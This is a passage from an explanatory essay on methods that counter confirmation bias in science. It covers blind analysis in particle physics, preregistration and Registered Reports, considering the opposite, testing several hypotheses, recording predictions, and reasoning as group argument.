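| C | 52 | 59 | None |
| D | 53 | 60 | None |
| E | 58 | 65 | Detector overheated |

Without the offset, the average is 52, which looks too high. She checks the logbook for run E, the highest, learns that the detector overheated, and drops the run. The average falls to 50.5, close to the textbook value, so she stops checking and never finds the fault in run A.

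With the offset, the average is 59, and she can't tell whether the true answer is above or below 50. But she can still see that A and E are equally far from the other runs. She checks both, drops both and gets 59 again. The colleague then reveals that the offset was 7, and she subtracts it to get 52. The offset leaves the differences between runs intact, so she can use them to find faults, but it removes the temptation to stop when the answer looks right.

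An analyst who sees the average fall after each correction might still guess where it is heading. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, describes how KTeV, an experiment on particle decays, hid the direction too:

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

The analysts knew neither the sign nor the constant C. If the sign had been negative and C had been 100, the physicist in the example would have seen 54, 49, 48, 47 and 42.

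Fermilab's experiment on the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, used two layers of blinding. An earlier experiment had differed from the theoretical prediction by about 3.5 standard deviations, so a confirmation might have pointed to unknown particles. According to *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025), physicists outside the collaboration set the frequency of the experiment's clock and kept it secret, and each analysis group had its own hidden offset. Near the end, the groups switched to a shared offset and compared results. The comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses, which the groups corrected without knowing whether this would bring the answer closer to the theory. The corrections amounted to a few parts per billion. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard,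 Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the total uncertainty as 127 parts per billion, so the errors would hardly have mattered here.

Blind analysis has a sound rationale, but there is little direct evidence that physicists need it. Roodman cites measurements of particle lifetimes that agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. Experimenters may have stopped checking once they matched earlier results, but they may also have overestimated their random errors. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that physicists have adopted a burdensome remedy for a problem that may not exist. He notes that the KTeV team had to reveal the sign early because hiding it prevented a full study of the errors, and that another team concentrated on removing background noise and missed a signal it could have seen on the first day.

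Golub's objection is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. Adding an offset takes little effort when a team is measuring one number, but it is much less useful in a search for new particles, where nobody knows in advance which part of the data to hide. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) says that a fully blind analysis requires the team to accept the result without changing any step after the reveal. Few people would want to publish a known mistake to meet that condition, but a team can correct the mistake openly and report both results.

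In 2015, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter recommended that other fields adapt blinding. They argue that it also exposes researchers to unexpected patterns that make them question their theory. In a psychology experiment, a data manager could shuffle the labels that show which treatment each participant received. The analyst would then decide which participants to exclude and which test to use before seeing the real labels.

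### Preregistration and Registered Reports

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes a dated plan of its hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data. Someone who tests 20 unrelated measures will probably get at least one false positive. If the plan names one measure as the main test, that test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and readers can see that the other 19 were secondary.

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and promises to publish the study whatever the result. The reviewers can't be harsher on results they dislike, as Mahoney's reviewers were, because there are no results yet. Researchers also have less to gain from a positive finding.

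In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The format may not have caused the whole difference, because authors choose which one to use. They may use Registered Reports to test ideas they doubt or to repeat other people's studies, and keep the ordinary format for results they already have.

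But 96% is implausible even without a comparison. If half of a field's hypotheses are true and its studies detect 80% of real effects, the share of positive results should be

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425

which is close to the figure for Registered Reports. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need to test almost nothing but true hypotheses, in studies that hardly ever miss an effect. The studies in Cohen's 1962 review would have missed about half of all medium-sized effects. Ordinary papers must therefore leave out many negative results or turn them into positive ones, though this calculation can't show how much of that a change of format would prevent.

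Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large US government-funded trials of heart disease treatments published before and after 2000. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 found a benefit. Of the 25 later trials, published when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Registration is a likely cause of the drop, but ordinary care had also improved by then, which left new treatments less room to help.

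Researchers often depart from their plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked the preregistered studies that earned a badge from *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Of the 27 studies, 25 deviated from the plan, and only one of those 25 papers disclosed every deviation. In a larger check by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues in 2023, more than half of the preregistered studies left out a planned hypothesis, and more than half added one. But the added hypotheses weren't clearly more likely to have significant results, so carelessness may explain many of the changes.

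The detail of the plan seems to matter, because a vague plan leaves researchers free to choose their analysis later. In 2024, Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined almost 16,000 test results from economics experiments. Preregistration alone did not reduce the signs of selective analysis, but these signs were less common when researchers had also written a full analysis plan.

Some deviations from an analysis plan are sensible, because data can turn out to be unsuitable for the planned test. Blind analysis has an advantage here because the analyst can look at an altered version of the data before choosing the test. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023) describes an experiment in which 120 teams answered the same questions with the same data. Sixty-one teams preregistered their analysis, and 59 developed it on altered data. The teams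 that used blinding deviated from their plans less often, and the two methods took about the same time. The experiment didn't measure which teams' conclusions were more accurate.

Researchers who plan a study in advance can still explore their data, provided that they label the results as exploratory and test them on new data. The psychologist Brian Nosek, who founded a widely used registry, explains in Nautilus' *The Trouble With Scientists* that researchers can't use the same data to suggest a hypothesis and to test it. To test the common worry that planning stifles discovery, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate Registered Reports and comparable ordinary papers in a 2021 study. The Registered Reports scored clearly higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. Planning takes time before the study starts, but some of that time is useful. Chris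 Hartgerink, a researcher interviewed in the Nautilus article, found his team's hypotheses difficult to write down, a sign that they hadn't been clear to begin with.

### Considering the opposite

Even if journals don't change their rules, a scientist can ask herself what she would think if a result had come out the other way. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Students with strong views on the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Without special instructions, students on both sides thought the study supporting their own view was better.

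The experimenters asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made little difference. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This removed the bias. The question makes people imagine the change Mahoney made when he kept the methods the same and switched the results.

The technique has also worked on people with relevant experience. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low price. The experts' estimates depended much less on that price when the experimenters first asked for reasons why it might be wrong. But more reasons aren't always better. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list ways a past event might have turned out differently. People asked for ten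 found it hard, and ended up more convinced that the outcome had been inevitable than people asked for two.

Considering the opposite is the best tested of the individual habits, but the experiments measured judgements minutes after participants were instructed to do it. They don't show that scientists would remember to consider the opposite without a prompt, especially when they liked a result. A reviewer could add this step to a checklist and complete it for every paper.

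### Keeping several hypotheses in play

The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued in 1890 that scientists come to love an explanation as a parent loves a child. His remedy was to raise a whole family of hypotheses and have no favourite. In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt turned this into a procedure he called strong inference:

1. List several possible explanations.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them.
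3. Carry it out so that the result is clear.
4. Divide the surviving explanations into more specific ones and repeat.

For example, suppose a biologist finds that fish in a warm lake are smaller than those in a cooler one. They may have less food, they may mature earlier, or predators may eat the large ones. If she only tests whether food is scarcer and finds that it is, the other two explanations are still possible. If she raises young fish in warm and cool tanks with plenty of food, and the warm fish still end up smaller, scarce food can't be the whole explanation.

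Platt thought this method explained the rapid progress of molecular biology. But he chose a field that was already successful, and it also had new instruments and problems that suited clear-cut experiments. In *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?*, Betini, Avgar and Fryxell (2017) found that only about a fifth of 100 papers tested more than one hypothesis, and eight tested more than two. They attribute this to cognitive biases and practical difficulties, since each extra hypothesis may need more treatments and data. They didn't test whether papers with several hypotheses were more often right.

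Some laboratory evidence comes from Wason's 2, 4, 6 task. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues told people to try to prove their guesses wrong. People changed the sets of numbers they tried, but solved the problem no more often. In another version, the experimenters said that there were two rules, called DAX and MED, and that 2, 4, 6 was a DAX. MED covered every set that was not a DAX. About 60% of people got the rule right at their first announcement, compared with 6 of Wason's 29 students. To learn about MED they had to try sets that broke their guess about DAX, so they found the informative cases without having to set out to disprove that guess. This supports Chamberlin's idea, but on a puzzle with only two rules, both known to exist. The case for using several hypotheses in real research still rests mostly on argument.

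### Writing predictions down

Charles Darwin made it a rule to write down at once any fact that contradicted his conclusions, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones (from his autobiography, quoted by Born).

Predictions are also easy to misremember. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A scientist who relies on memory will probably think she expected her results, and so miss the chance to learn from surprises.

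Before each experiment, a scientist can take a minute to write down the expected result and its probability. The forecasting tournament shows that people can be scored on such predictions, but it didn't compare people who wrote them down with people who didn't. No published trial seems to have tested whether scientists who keep such a record do better research.

### Reasoning as argument

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge other people's arguments, rather than to help individuals find the truth alone. On this theory, we should expect confirmation bias, because someone who wants to persuade needs arguments for her own side. The bias does little harm in a debate, because each side looks for its own evidence and finds the flaws in the other's.

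The theory predicts that people will be more critical of other people's arguments than of their own. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested this in 2016. People solved some logic problems and gave their reasons, then judged what they thought were other participants' answers, one of which was their own. Among people who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong.

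It also predicts that groups will do well where individuals fail. David Moshman and Molly Geil gave Wason's card problem to college students in 1998. Of 32 students working alone, 9% chose the right cards. Of 20 groups of five or six students, 75% did. The groups didn't simply copy a member who already knew the answer. If 9% of students can solve the problem alone, the chance that a group of five contains at least one of them is

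1 − 0.91⁵ = 0.38

and for a group of six it is 0.43. The groups succeeded almost twice as often as that, so discussion must have helped some of them find an answer that no member would have found alone.

If Mercier and Sperber are right, scientists can correct one another's errors even when they can't remove their own biases. A physicist may defend her theory for life, as long as her rivals can examine the evidence and publish their objections. The laboratory meetings Dunbar observed fit this view well, since colleagues often supplied explanations the presenter had missed.

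Groups may do less well in research than on the card problem, because the card problem's answer is easy to demonstrate. Anyone who sees that the 7 could have a D on the back can show the others. A dispute about whether immigration weakens support for social programmes can't be settled that way. The groups' success is also weak evidence about what reasoning evolved to do, since several people might solve a problem better than one in any case.

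Discussion also needs real disagreement. When people who already agree talk to one another, they often end up with more extreme views. Lakens, in *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism*, cites evidence that groups may decide better with members who truly disagree than with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the majority. Scientists can bring in real opponents through an adversarial collaboration, in which the opposing sides design a study together and agree beforehand which result would support which theory. Lakens warns that participants can protect their theories by staying vague about what they predict.

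Correction can also take decades. Nautilus gives the example of Barbara McClintock, whose colleagues derided her idea that genes can move around chromosomes, long before it won her a Nobel Prize. Nosek points out that nobody knows how many good ideas were also derided and never recovered.

### Procedures still depend on people

People have to understand a procedure to use it well. A scientist who numbers her mice and hides the labels, but puts all the drugged mice in one cage, has not blinded herself. Preregistration doesn't make a bad plan good. Most of the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned in 1971 recommended too few animals for a repeat experiment, and preregistering the experiment would not have made it any less likely to miss a real effect. The teams in the immigration study could each have preregistered their analysis and still reached different answers.

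Procedures also don't determine which hypotheses scientists test. In the earlier example of a field where everyone reasoned perfectly, many replications still failed, mostly because few of the hypotheses were true. Blinding the experiments wouldn't have made more of them true. The scientists would have needed to choose better hypotheses, which depends on their knowledge and judgement.
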